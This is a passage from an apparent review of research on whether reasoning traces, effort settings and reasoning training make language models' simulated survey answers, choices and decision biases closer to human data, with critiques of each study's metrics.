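A model might also reproduce what people say but miss how a situation changes what they do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people. Four tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behavior and 15 check whether relationships between answers hold, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk. The simulated participants completed questionnaires or chose what to do in a described situation. One test measures whether simulated participants disclose more on a casual-looking website than on a professional one, as real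 people did.

With personas that listed only demographic facts, GPT-5 scored 60.02 out of 100 at minimal reasoning and 59.07 at medium. The two scores are best read as a tie. The study tested only two reasoning levels and did not run significance tests.

The score is also a weak measure of how closely simulations match people on the 11 behavior tests. It compares how often simulated people do something in two conditions, and gives more points for a larger ratio in the right direction, regardless of the size of the human effect. If people disclose 1.4 times as often on the casual website, a simulation that matched that ratio would get about 54 points, while one with a ratio of 10 would get 75. GPT-5's score could therefore fall if reasoning made its reactions more realistic but less extreme.

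Reasoning did seem to help in one case, when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 personas written around the topic of each test. The personas pushed its answers toward extremes, which lowered its attitude scores by 27 points at minimal reasoning but only 18 at medium. As with the German twins, the effect of reasoning depended on what else was in the prompt.

These tests also complicate the finding about model size. GPT-4.1 scored 50.36, about 10 points below the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 5 points below the smaller Flash-Lite. One possible reason is that models state percentages in SimBench, whereas in these tests they pick an answer for each simulated person. A larger model may be better at describing how careless people are about security without being any better at answering as a careless person would.

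### Newer models and more levels of effort

The most useful evidence on newer models comes from a related task, estimating facts about populations. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, most of them at low, medium and high effort. The 400 questions included what percentage of Germans score extremely high on conscientiousness and how many Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Many of the questions concern health or salaries, so the results are only indirect evidence about predicting survey answers.

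Accuracy showed no significant trend with effort across the nine models. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was 23.6% of the true value at low effort and 22.9% at both higher levels, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 24% throughout. GPT-5.2 did improve, from an error of 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, but this only brought it level with GPT-4.1, an older chat model that had an error of 38.7% without any reasoning. The two smaller GPT-5 models also became more accurate with each increase in effort, though they remained far behind.

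A low token limit can distort a comparison by leaving many questions unanswered. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Its error was 5.9%, against 24.2% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but the questions it answered under the lower limit were probably the easier ones.

More reasoning also did little to improve how well the models estimated their own uncertainty. Hobor and colleagues asked the models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. The ranges widened with more effort, but not enough to make a significant difference.

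*What Would GPT Click* (2026) had GPT-5.2 simulate where users of an interface would click first, a task closer to everyday behavior. It found no significant difference between the clicks made with reasoning off and those made at medium effort.

### What happens between and beyond the settings

Most of these studies compare only two settings, so they could miss a better one in between. A study could also miss gains that occur below its lowest setting. SimBench's comparison for o4-mini, for example, starts at low effort, when the model is already reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano made most of its gain in respondent coverage between no reasoning and low effort, and GPT-5.2 made most of its gain in estimation between low and medium effort.

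Requesting more reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the model does much more of it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that moving from low to high effort barely changed the average trace length on arithmetic problems and made only a small difference on most other tasks. If a model's answers don't get closer to people's at a higher effort setting, extra reasoning may not help, or the model may have hardly done any. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many reasoning tokens the model used at each setting.

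The budgets were also modest by current standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at most 4,000 tokens on SimBench, and GPT-5 ran at medium effort or lower on the security tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini date from early 2025, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may use long reasoning traces differently.

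## Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Prompting a model to reason and training it to reason can have different effects on how closely its answers match people's, because training also changes the model's weights.

Two survey studies found little benefit from prompted or trained reasoning. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference between direct and step-by-step prompts in the accuracy or variety of the answers. With both prompts, the models tended to express a single viewpoint regardless of the demographic features they were given. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the default reasoning traces of two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, did not consistently bring answers closer to those of demographic subgroups and sometimes moved them further away. Verbalized distributions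 without open-ended reasoning could match people well.

Three larger studies found clearer effects, but in different directions.

### Background notes for noodle shoppers

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a shopping survey that 52 young Koreans completed in 2010. The participants imagined a weekly trip to the supermarket, where one of three brands of instant noodles had a promotion: a coupon, a free third pack, a free gift or a prize draw. Across the 12 combinations of brand and promotion, they said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. The data had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

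Ten models answered as these 52 people, five times for each promotion. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open Qwen and Llama models. The prompt described each person's demographics, attitudes and preferences among the three brands. The models answered directly, after a free reasoning trace, or after a guided trace that had to cover Korean supermarket shopping in general and then the person.

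| Setting | Correlation with human pattern across promotions | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.759 | 0.264 |
| Free trace | 0.722 | 0.286 |
| Guided trace | 0.692 | 0.290 |

The correlation fell by similar amounts at each step. Adding a trace worsened JSD, and guiding the trace made little further difference.

Moon and colleagues describe this decline as consistent across model families and sizes, but they give figures only for the average over all models, promotions and response types, so it is unclear whether reasoning worsened all three kinds of answer equally. They report no confidence intervals for these averages, which are also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Averaging the ten models' correlations gives about 0.74 for brand choice but only 0.30 for the number of packs, so an overall figure of 0.76 must come from a different calculation. For these reasons, the differences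 between settings are more useful than the averages themselves.

These differences are also fairly small. Persona format had a larger effect than reasoning in the figures from Moon and colleagues, although they call reasoning the largest of the three prompt effects they tested. Presenting the same facts about a person as structured data instead of a short description raised the correlation by 0.080 and lowered JSD by 0.046. The gap between no trace and a guided trace was 0.067 for correlation and 0.026 for JSD.

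More importantly, the traces contained background assumptions about each person, not reasoning about what to buy. The model wrote one set per person before seeing any promotion, and the prompt instructed it not to choose a brand or a quantity. The software then pasted each set into the questions about all 12 promotions, and the model had to reply with two numbers. The result shows that extra background written by a model can make its later answers less accurate, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a model reasons about the purchase.

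Moon and colleagues suggest that a trace commits the model to one justification and so narrows its answers. That is plausible, but they don't report how the spread of answers changed with reasoning. The notes could also have done harm by adding wrong guesses about the person or by distracting the model from the promotion. Such distraction would help explain why the correlation across promotions fell.

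The study also compared the models with a pooled human baseline, which predicts the same overall human distribution for every promotion. This comparison doesn't separate the reasoning settings.

| Answer | Measure | Pooled human baseline | Best model | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy | JSD | 0.001 | 0.003 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 10 |
| Which brand | JSD | 0.074 | 0.014 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 5 of 10 |
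| How many packs | Wasserstein distance | 0.641 | 1.467 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 10 |

People bought noodles about 95% of the time, and four of the models simulated a purchase every time. The baseline is hard to beat on whether people bought noodles and how many packs they bought, because it uses the real answers and the promotions changed them only modestly. The models had more relevant information for brand choice, since the prompt listed each person's preferences and named the brand on offer.

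### Step-by-step prompts in business experiments

In other experiments, the model reasoned about the decision itself. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) simulated nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, what minimum price to set in an auction and whether to buy a product that involves a long wait. An earlier project had repeated all nine with new participants at several sites, which provided good human data for comparison.

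Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models but tried chain-of-thought prompting only on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, by adding an instruction to explain its reasoning first. The standard prompt already allowed up to 300 words, and in the inventory experiment it included an instruction to think twice about each order, so the comparison is not strictly between reasoning and no reasoning.

The table shows Wasserstein distances from the human answers for some of the 24 conditions, at two temperatures. Lower is better, and the units differ between experiments.

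| Condition | Temperature 0.5, standard → step by step | Temperature 1.0, standard → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, customer pays for stock | 1.07 → 0.69 | 1.97 → 0.62 |
| Inventory, owner pays for stock | 1.51 → 1.59 | 1.85 → 1.47 |
| Forecasting, unstable demand | 21.21 → 11.91 | 19.21 → 11.98 |
| Auction, one bidder | 7.42 → 10.92 | 7.95 → 10.97 |
| Queue, no informed buyers | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.26 |
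| Ordering, high-profit product | 33.34 → 26.91 | 34.30 → 46.05 |
| Ordering, low-profit product | 63.33 → 44.86 | 27.06 → 31.23 |

Step-by-step prompting reduced the distance in 16 of the 24 conditions at a temperature of 0.5 and in 17 at 1.0. Many of the changes were small. For the high-profit and low-profit products, prompting helped at one temperature and hurt at the other, which suggests that some of the differences are noise. Forecasting improved by a large amount at both temperatures, although Zhang and colleagues write that prompting made the results of that experiment worse.

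The reported improvements of nearly 100% come from higher temperatures, at which the standard prompt sometimes produced absurdly large numbers. In one auction condition, the standard prompt's Wasserstein distance was about 6 × 10²⁰. Preventing such answers is useful, but it doesn't show that reasoning made ordinary answers more human.

#### Better averages, little change in spread

Zhang and colleagues separated errors in the mean from errors in the standard deviation. Changes in the overall distance from people's answers mostly followed changes in the mean, and the standard deviation improved in only some experiments. This limits how much prompting could help, because errors in the standard deviation accounted for more than 70% of Llama's distance from people in four of the nine experiments.

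In the inventory experiment, participants ran a shop for 25 days and decided each morning how many widgets to stock. People order more when they finance the stock themselves than when their customers do, possibly because they keep separate mental accounts for the two kinds of payment. Llama showed the same pattern. With step-by-step prompting, its mean order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 widgets when the owner financed the stock and from 7.9 to 9.5 when the customers did.

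Both averages moved closer to the human averages and to the normative answer. In the printed instructions, each widget costs $1 and sells for $2, and demand is the sum of three dice, so an order of 10 or 11 maximizes expected profit. In this case, more careful calculation happened to bring the model closer to people. But the difference between the two payment schemes, which the experiment was designed to reveal, shrank from about 1.3 widgets to 0.5.

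To study the spread, Zhang and colleagues used a more structured prompt that divided the reasoning into stages, such as analyzing demand and then costs. A second model, Qwen2.5 32B, scored the resulting traces for several habits. The clearest sign of a poor match was "freezing", in which Llama cited uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same decision round after round. Simulated participants who froze more tended to match people less closely, especially in how much their decisions varied. Real participants often reacted to the latest result, even when there was no good reason to. Simulated participants generally matched people better when their traces showed them adjusting to earlier outcomes or averaging past signals.

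These are correlations within the reasoning condition, so they don't show that reasoning caused the freezing. As with the noodle shoppers, more guidance on how to reason did not make the model's answers more human. The structured prompt did worse than the simple instruction, reducing the distance in only 14 of the 24 conditions at a temperature of 1.0.

Changing the sampling settings had a more consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues tuned temperature and related settings, which reduced the distances for Qwen2.5 32B by 12% to 76%. However, they chose the settings by comparing the output with human answers, which researchers replacing human participants would not have. The best settings also differed between experiments, and temperatures above 1.5 often produced unusable output.

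### Predicting where annotators disagree

Neither of these studies tested training. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between prompted and trained reasoning in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. Annotators are people who label text for researchers, for example by marking whether a social media post is hateful. They often disagree, and a model that could predict these disagreements would help researchers decide which items need human judgement.

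Ni and colleagues used five datasets with yes-or-no labels: one on hate speech, one on which chatbot answers people find more helpful, and three on positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in posts. They took 1,000 random items and 200 high-disagreement items from each dataset. On the high-disagreement items, between a third and a half of the annotators held the minority view.

Ni and colleagues compared three ways of answering at five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. A chat model answered directly or with chain-of-thought prompting, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family answered after its usual reasoning trace. At each size, both models came from the same base model. Ni and colleagues also varied whether the prompt included five labelled examples and whether the model gave a verbalized or a sampled distribution. They ran all 60 resulting setups on all five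 datasets.

The main results use verbalized distributions, which had a lower TVD than sampled distributions in 98% of comparisons on high-disagreement items. The sampled distributions were at a disadvantage because they came from prompting the model ten times for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that predicts this label correctly should give the same answer every time, so its sampled distribution would show no disagreement.

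#### Variance correlation

Besides TVD, the study used a measure called variance correlation. If a share p of annotators say yes to an item, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p). It is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, across all the items in a dataset, between this variance and the one implied by the model's predicted share q:

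Variance correlation = Corr[p(1 − p), q(1 − q)]

A high value means that the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more, but the predicted shares can still be wrong. If 20% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%, the two variances are identical. TVD would detect this error, so a study needs both measures.

#### How the wins are counted

Ni and colleagues report that reasoning models beat chat models on total variation distance (TVD) in 62% of 50 comparisons on random items, but in only 18% on high-disagreement items. On variance correlation, the reasoning models won 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that this kind of reasoning training makes models worse at modeling disagreement.

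These win rates are easy to misread. The detailed results reproduce the 40% and the 18% only if a reasoning model had to beat its chat model both with and without step-by-step prompting. If all three ways of answering were equally good, the reasoning model would win about a third of such contests, not half. Comparing it with each version of the chat model separately gives a different picture:

| Measure | Reported win rate | Against direct answers | Against step-by-step answers |
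|---|---|---|---|
| TVD, random items | 62% | 80% | 60–70%, depending on ties |
| Variance correlation, random items | 40% | 72% | 52% |
| TVD, high-disagreement items | 18% | About 50% | 22% |

On random items, the reasoning models did better than a chat model that answered directly. On items where people disagreed a lot, they did about equally well. They were clearly worse only when the chat model also reasoned step by step, and then only on the high-disagreement items.

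Win rates also hide the size of the differences. The next table averages the results over the five datasets and five model sizes.

| Measure | Examples in prompt | Chat model, direct | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD, random items | No | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| TVD, random items | Yes | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| TVD, high-disagreement items | No | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |
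| TVD, high-disagreement items | Yes | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| Variance correlation, random items | No | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Variance correlation, random items | Yes | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.244 |

On average, the reasoning models were slightly better than the chat models at telling which random items people would disagree about. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that their training makes them worse at modeling disagreement in general.

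The results on high-disagreement items depend heavily on how the researchers chose those items. The true share is always between a third and two thirds, so a fixed guess of 50% is never off by more than 0.17, which is better than any of the averages in the table. A model can therefore lower its TVD on these items just by moving all its predictions toward 50%, even if it can't tell which items are contentious. On random items, most of which have much less disagreement, the same shift would raise its TVD.

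The predictions fit this explanation. Ni and colleagues examined 40 hate-speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the corresponding chat model, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different answers. V3 predicted more disagreement on 87.5% of them. R1 tended to apply the written definition of hate speech as if everyone else would too, while V3's answers more often covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, but V3's answer was that people on the left might find an attack on it offensive. The reasoning models may therefore have predicted annotators' answers with more confidence, which makes predictions better when people mostly agree but worse when they don't.

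#### Step-by-step prompts and longer traces

Chat models usually did better with step-by-step prompting than when answering directly, with lower TVD in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on high-disagreement items. On the high-disagreement items, when the prompt had no examples, step-by-step prompting lowered TVD in 24 of 25 comparisons, and the average fell from 0.260 to 0.211. When the prompt had examples, it lowered TVD in only 11 of 25, and the average barely changed. Examples may make written reasoning less useful because both can show the model that annotators often disagree.

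Ni and colleagues also made the four reasoning models they could run themselves, which ranged from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, write longer traces by inserting "Wait" once or twice when a model would have stopped. On high-disagreement items, the longer traces did better in 60% of 40 comparisons after one extension and 57.5% after two, but neither result was statistically significant. On random items, one extension lowered TVD in 65% of comparisons, which was significant at the 5% level. The test showed no sign that longer traces made these models worse, and it leaves open whether they help a little.

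#### The models differ in more than reasoning

The two models in each pair share a base model but differ in their later training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a reasoning trace. Four of the five reasoning models are distilled, meaning they learned to write traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and only the largest went through R1's reinforcement learning.

The 8-billion-parameter pair complicates the comparison further. Meta's own chat model refused to classify hate speech, so Ni and colleagues replaced it with Tülu 3.1, another chat model built on the same base. Tülu's last stage of training was reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which partly reverses the supposed contrast between the two kinds of training at this size. The sampling temperature also differed, at 0 for the chat models' verbalized distributions and 0.6 for the reasoning models.

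### The same reasoning model, before and after its trace

Comparing a reasoning model's answers before and after its own trace avoids this problem because the weights stay the same. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with seven open models, including gpt-oss-20b, Olmo 3 32B Think and two distilled R1 models. The questions came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each item. In two of its three parts, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

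Chen and colleagues calculated each model's distribution from token probabilities. After the trace, JSD was lower in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset part. The drops were modest; gpt-oss-20b's JSD, for example, fell from 0.095 to 0.077 on one part and from 0.145 to 0.119 on another. The only two increases came from ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B.

On one part of the dataset, five of the seven models became less likely to pick the majority answer after reasoning, yet for four of those five, JSD fell, meaning their answer distributions moved closer to the human one. Scoring only majority answers would have made reasoning look harmful.

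The team then tested whether a trace controls the whole distribution of answers by giving each model traces that the other models had written. The trace largely determined the top answer, and the choice of trace explained about 99% of the variation in how often the models picked the majority answer. The model's existing tendencies had more influence on how close the full distribution was to people's. The model reading the trace explained 68% to 83% of the variation in JSD, while the choice of trace explained only 9% to 22%.

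The researchers cut the traces into ten parts and found that most of the traces' influence on the top answer came from the last parts. When models judged sentences from the MNLI dataset, the trace explained 38% of the variation in accuracy after eight parts, 65% after nine and more than 99% after all ten. Traces often end with an explicit conclusion, which probably explains the jump.

This study gives better evidence about traces than a comparison between separate models does, and its result mildly favors reasoning. But a model trained to reason first may answer unusually badly without a trace, so the improvement may partly reflect a poor baseline. A chat model trained to answer directly might not have the same problem.

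### Why step-by-step prompting helps in one study and hurts in another

The three main studies all asked for reasoning in the prompt, but they asked for different things.

| | Noodle shoppers | Business experiments | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the reasoning | The shopper's background | The decision | How clear or ambiguous the text is |
| Main type of distribution | Sampled, with personas | Sampled, without detailed personas | Verbalized |
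| Goal in the prompt | Answer as this person | Maximize profit | Predict how annotators split |
| Effect of prompted reasoning | Slightly worse on average | Mixed, more often better | Usually better |

The type of distribution is one likely cause. With a verbalized distribution, the model can consider several views in a single trace and give each one a share. With a sampled distribution, it has to end each trace with one choice, so disagreement appears only if it reaches different conclusions in different traces. If the model argues convincingly for the most common choice, the sampled answers will be less varied.

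This can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step prompting sometimes improved sampled distributions too. In the annotator study, when the prompt contained no examples, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average TVD on high-disagreement items from 0.47 to 0.40. Llama's direct answers were nearly always the same label, and writing out its reasoning seems to have introduced some variety. Tülu's direct answers were already more varied, and step-by-step prompting raised its TVD from 0.32 to 0.37. How reasoning changes the spread of answers may depend on how repetitive the model's direct answers were. But reasoning doesn't always add variety to repetitive answers, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

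The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. A trace can reveal that a post is sarcastic or that a word has two meanings, which are reasons for annotators to disagree. It is harder to infer from a shopper's age and attitudes how many packs they will buy. In the business experiments, the model's goal was to maximize profit, so the trace helped when pursuing that goal moved the model's average closer to what people did and hurt when it moved the average further away.

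In the annotator study, the models were told to consider disagreement in every setup, including those without step-by-step prompting. The step-by-step version added an instruction to reason about how clear or ambiguous the text was. It therefore tests reasoning about disagreement, which may work better than a general request to think first.

The direct evidence on whether such instructions help is mixed. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B predict how annotators would label sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical relations between sentences. Telling it to reason about the annotators' diverse perspectives improved its predictions by a small but statistically significant amount. But GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on *SimBench* with a step-by-step prompt of this kind.

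Ruiz and colleagues also tried using more computation without lengthening the traces. They had the model state a full distribution for each question ten times, then averaged the results. This reduced the error on all four datasets. On sarcasm, for instance, the Wasserstein distance fell from 1.00 to 0.91.

Picking one of the ten answers worked less well. A common method in mathematics is to have a second model score every step of each trace, then keep the answer whose trace scores best. On sarcasm, that gave a distance of 1.01, no better than a single attempt. Choosing the best answer with hindsight would have reduced the distance to 0.51, so some of the ten were much closer to the human distribution, but the step-by-step scores didn't identify them.

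## Gambles and decision biases

Most of the studies so far asked models to predict what people would say, or to answer as a described person. When a model makes its own choices, it isn't instructed to resemble anyone, so any human pattern in those choices comes from its training. Psychologists have used gambles and short decision scenarios to measure such patterns for decades, so researchers have plenty of human data to compare with a model's choices.

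In a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a coin flip that pays either another $1,000 or nothing. The flip's expected value, or average payoff, is also $500, so someone who maximizes expected value would find the two options equally good, but most people take the sure $500.

In the second version, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip that costs either $1,000 or nothing. Most people now choose the flip. In both versions, you end up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Only the description changes, from gains to losses, and the effect of such a change is called framing.

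Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Most people refuse a coin flip that wins or loses $1,000, even though its expected value is zero. Economists measure loss aversion with a parameter, λ. Someone with a λ of 2 needs a possible win of at least $2,000 to accept a possible loss of $1,000, and someone with a λ of 1 has no loss aversion.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number they have just considered. People who first consider whether the original flip is worth more or less than $900 tend to price it higher than people who first consider $100.

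### Less biased, more consistent or more human

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models the two versions of the coin flip and other classic questions. They sorted the answers into three categories rather than placing them on a single scale from human to rational. For the coin flip, taking the sure option both times counted as rational, and taking it only in the first version counted as human-like. Everything else went into a third category, including flipping the coin both times, although that is just as consistent as never flipping it.

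In a study of twelve chat models, the larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about probabilities and forecasts. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, and the study did not vary how much they reasoned.

Suppose 80% of people take the sure option in the gain version and 30% take it in the loss version. The table compares four imaginary models with these made-up figures to show how the possible outcomes can differ.

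| Model | Takes the sure option (gains / losses) | Framing shift | Same answer when asked twice | Average TVD from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the frame | 100% / 0% | 100 points | 100% | 0.25 |
| Always takes the sure option | 100% / 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.45 |
| Chooses at random | 50% / 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Shifts the opposite way | 30% / 80% | −50 points | 63% | 0.50 |

If reasoning turned the first model into the second, it would remove the framing bias, leave the answers just as repeatable, and almost double their distance from people's. The random model also has no framing bias, but its answers are often inconsistent. The last model's framing shift is the same size as people's but in the opposite direction, so a measure that ignores direction would give both the same bias score, even though this model is the furthest from people.

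Less bias, more consistency and more similarity to humans are therefore separate results, and measuring one may reveal little about the others.

### Six biases at four reasoning ceilings

If a reasoning trace works like deliberation in dual-process theory, longer traces should weaken these biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction with 30 short scenarios about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Besides framing, anchoring and loss aversion, they covered:

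- escalation of commitment, or putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent
- the availability heuristic, or judging something likely because examples come easily to mind
- confirmation bias, or favoring evidence for what one already believes.

Each scenario has a control version and a version that adds the manipulation, such as an anchor. The model answers each by picking one of 7 or 11 ordered options. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version and calculated a signed bias score:

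s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_C is the average option number in the control version, μ_T is the average with the manipulation, and n is the number of options. The value of k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. If an anchor moves the average answer from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, and people would move the same way, s is 0.2. The score can run from −1 to 1, and its absolute value, |s|, is the size of the shift.

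The seven models came from four families. Kraishan ran the reasoning models with requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and the chat models without reasoning, making 12,350 calls in total. Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used.

| Model | Ceiling of 0 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
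| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 (excluded) | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 1,074 (excluded) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The number of tokens the models spent on reasoning had little to do with the ceiling requested. Claude stayed under every ceiling but never came near the higher ones. The service that passed the requests to OpenAI converted each ceiling into an effort level, and for GPT-5.1 all three positive ceilings produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the ceiling, in 79% and 52% of calls respectively when it was 1,024 tokens. They also reasoned when the ceiling was 0, so Kraishan excluded those answers and used each family's chat model as the no-reasoning comparison.

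GPT-5.1's reasoning hardly grew when the requested ceiling rose eightfold, so Kraishan related the bias scores to the number of tokens actually used. An analysis based only on the ceilings might have concluded that the model's biases stay the same as it reasons more.

#### No reliable drop in bias

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model. In all four families, average |s| was slightly higher for the reasoning model than for the comparison model without reasoning. The pooled difference was 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so it may be due to chance.

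Claude and GPT-5.1 provide the cleanest evidence, because Kraishan could turn their reasoning off without changing the weights. Both moved slightly further from the human direction as they reasoned more. The fitted trends imply that s, which runs from −1 to 1, fell by about 0.05 for Claude and 0.07 for GPT-5.1 between no reasoning and their usual amount. For GPT-5.1, |s| also rose from 0.243 to 0.299, but this is effectively a comparison between reasoning off and reasoning on.

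The differences between biases were much larger than any effect of reasoning:

| Bias | Average signed score | 95% confidence interval | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | No |
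| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. Framing reliably moved answers by about a third of the scale in the opposite direction to the one expected of people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were also reversed on average in every model, but each was tested with only five scenarios, too few to establish a reliable reversal.

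Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number before answering. This lowered the average score on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 overall, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

#### What the bias score leaves open

Kraishan used only five scenarios per bias and took the human direction from the benchmark that supplied them, without testing a new sample of people. This matters most for the reversals. Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone would not make seven models lean the same way. But all seven saw the same scenarios with the same values of k, so an oddly worded scenario or a wrong sign could affect them all alike. Giving the scenarios to people would help to show whether the scenarios caused the reversals.

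The loss-aversion scores are also hard to interpret. Kraishan suggests that a risk-neutral expected-value maximizer would show the same reversal on these questions. If so, a model that reasons its way to the normative answer would get a larger |s| and look more biased. |s| may then be a poor measure of rationality for loss aversion, and because this bias has the largest scores, it could hide an improvement on the others.

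Chance also inflates |s|, since two sets of ten answers will usually differ a little even if the manipulation has no effect, so a model with more varied answers can look more biased than it is. Although the ceilings went up to 8,192 tokens, the highest average for any scenario was about 3,400, so the results don't show what much longer traces would do.

Kraishan notes that earlier work found DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, more resistant to framing than other models, but no more resistant to other biases. This finding is compatible with a reversal, because a test only for the human pattern would count a model that shifts the opposite way as resistant.

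### Choosing by expected value

A direct comparison with people comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices, based on three pairs of gambles:

| First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
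| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The models answered each question ten times, and the researchers calculated the share of answers in which the models chose each option. They correlated these shares across questions with the shares of people who chose each option, and with the choices of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected value.

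The models formed two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the expected-value maximizer. For the chat models, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. The chat models were slightly closer to people, but the highest correlation between people and any of the seven commercial models tested was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

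People's choices correlated only 0.14 with those of the expected-value maximizer, so a model that matched the maximizer perfectly would also correlate only 0.14 with people. Ge and colleagues point out that the correlation is probably low because they selected gambles of the kind on which people depart most from expected value. On more ordinary gambles, a model could move closer to both expected value and people's choices.

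#### Human in some ways and not in others

In this study, chat models were slightly closer to people in which gambles they took, but reasoning models were closer in consistency. Changing the order of the options or switching between gains and losses often changed the chat models' choices but barely affected the reasoning models. People were also much less sensitive to either change than the chat models were.

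Every model's answers were more concentrated on one choice than the human group's were. This comparison is a little unfair because the human figure combines 360 people with different tastes, while each model's figure comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly. The difference still matters for silicon sampling, which needs to reproduce disagreement between people.

Some questions replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. On these questions, all seven commercial models became more like people and less like the expected-value maximizer. The change was large for chat models and moderate for reasoning models. People, by contrast, moved toward expected value, which probably explains part of the reasoning models' greater similarity to people.

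When Ge and colleagues also asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models' choices moved toward expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. This is weak evidence about reasoning before a choice, because the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a chat model could state its choice first and justify it afterwards.

#### Training or trace

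Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the groups. For example, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B was much closer to the expected-value maximizer than the ordinary chat version was, and slightly further from people. Qwen3 30B showed the same pattern. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, however, was closer to the maximizer and also slightly closer to people.

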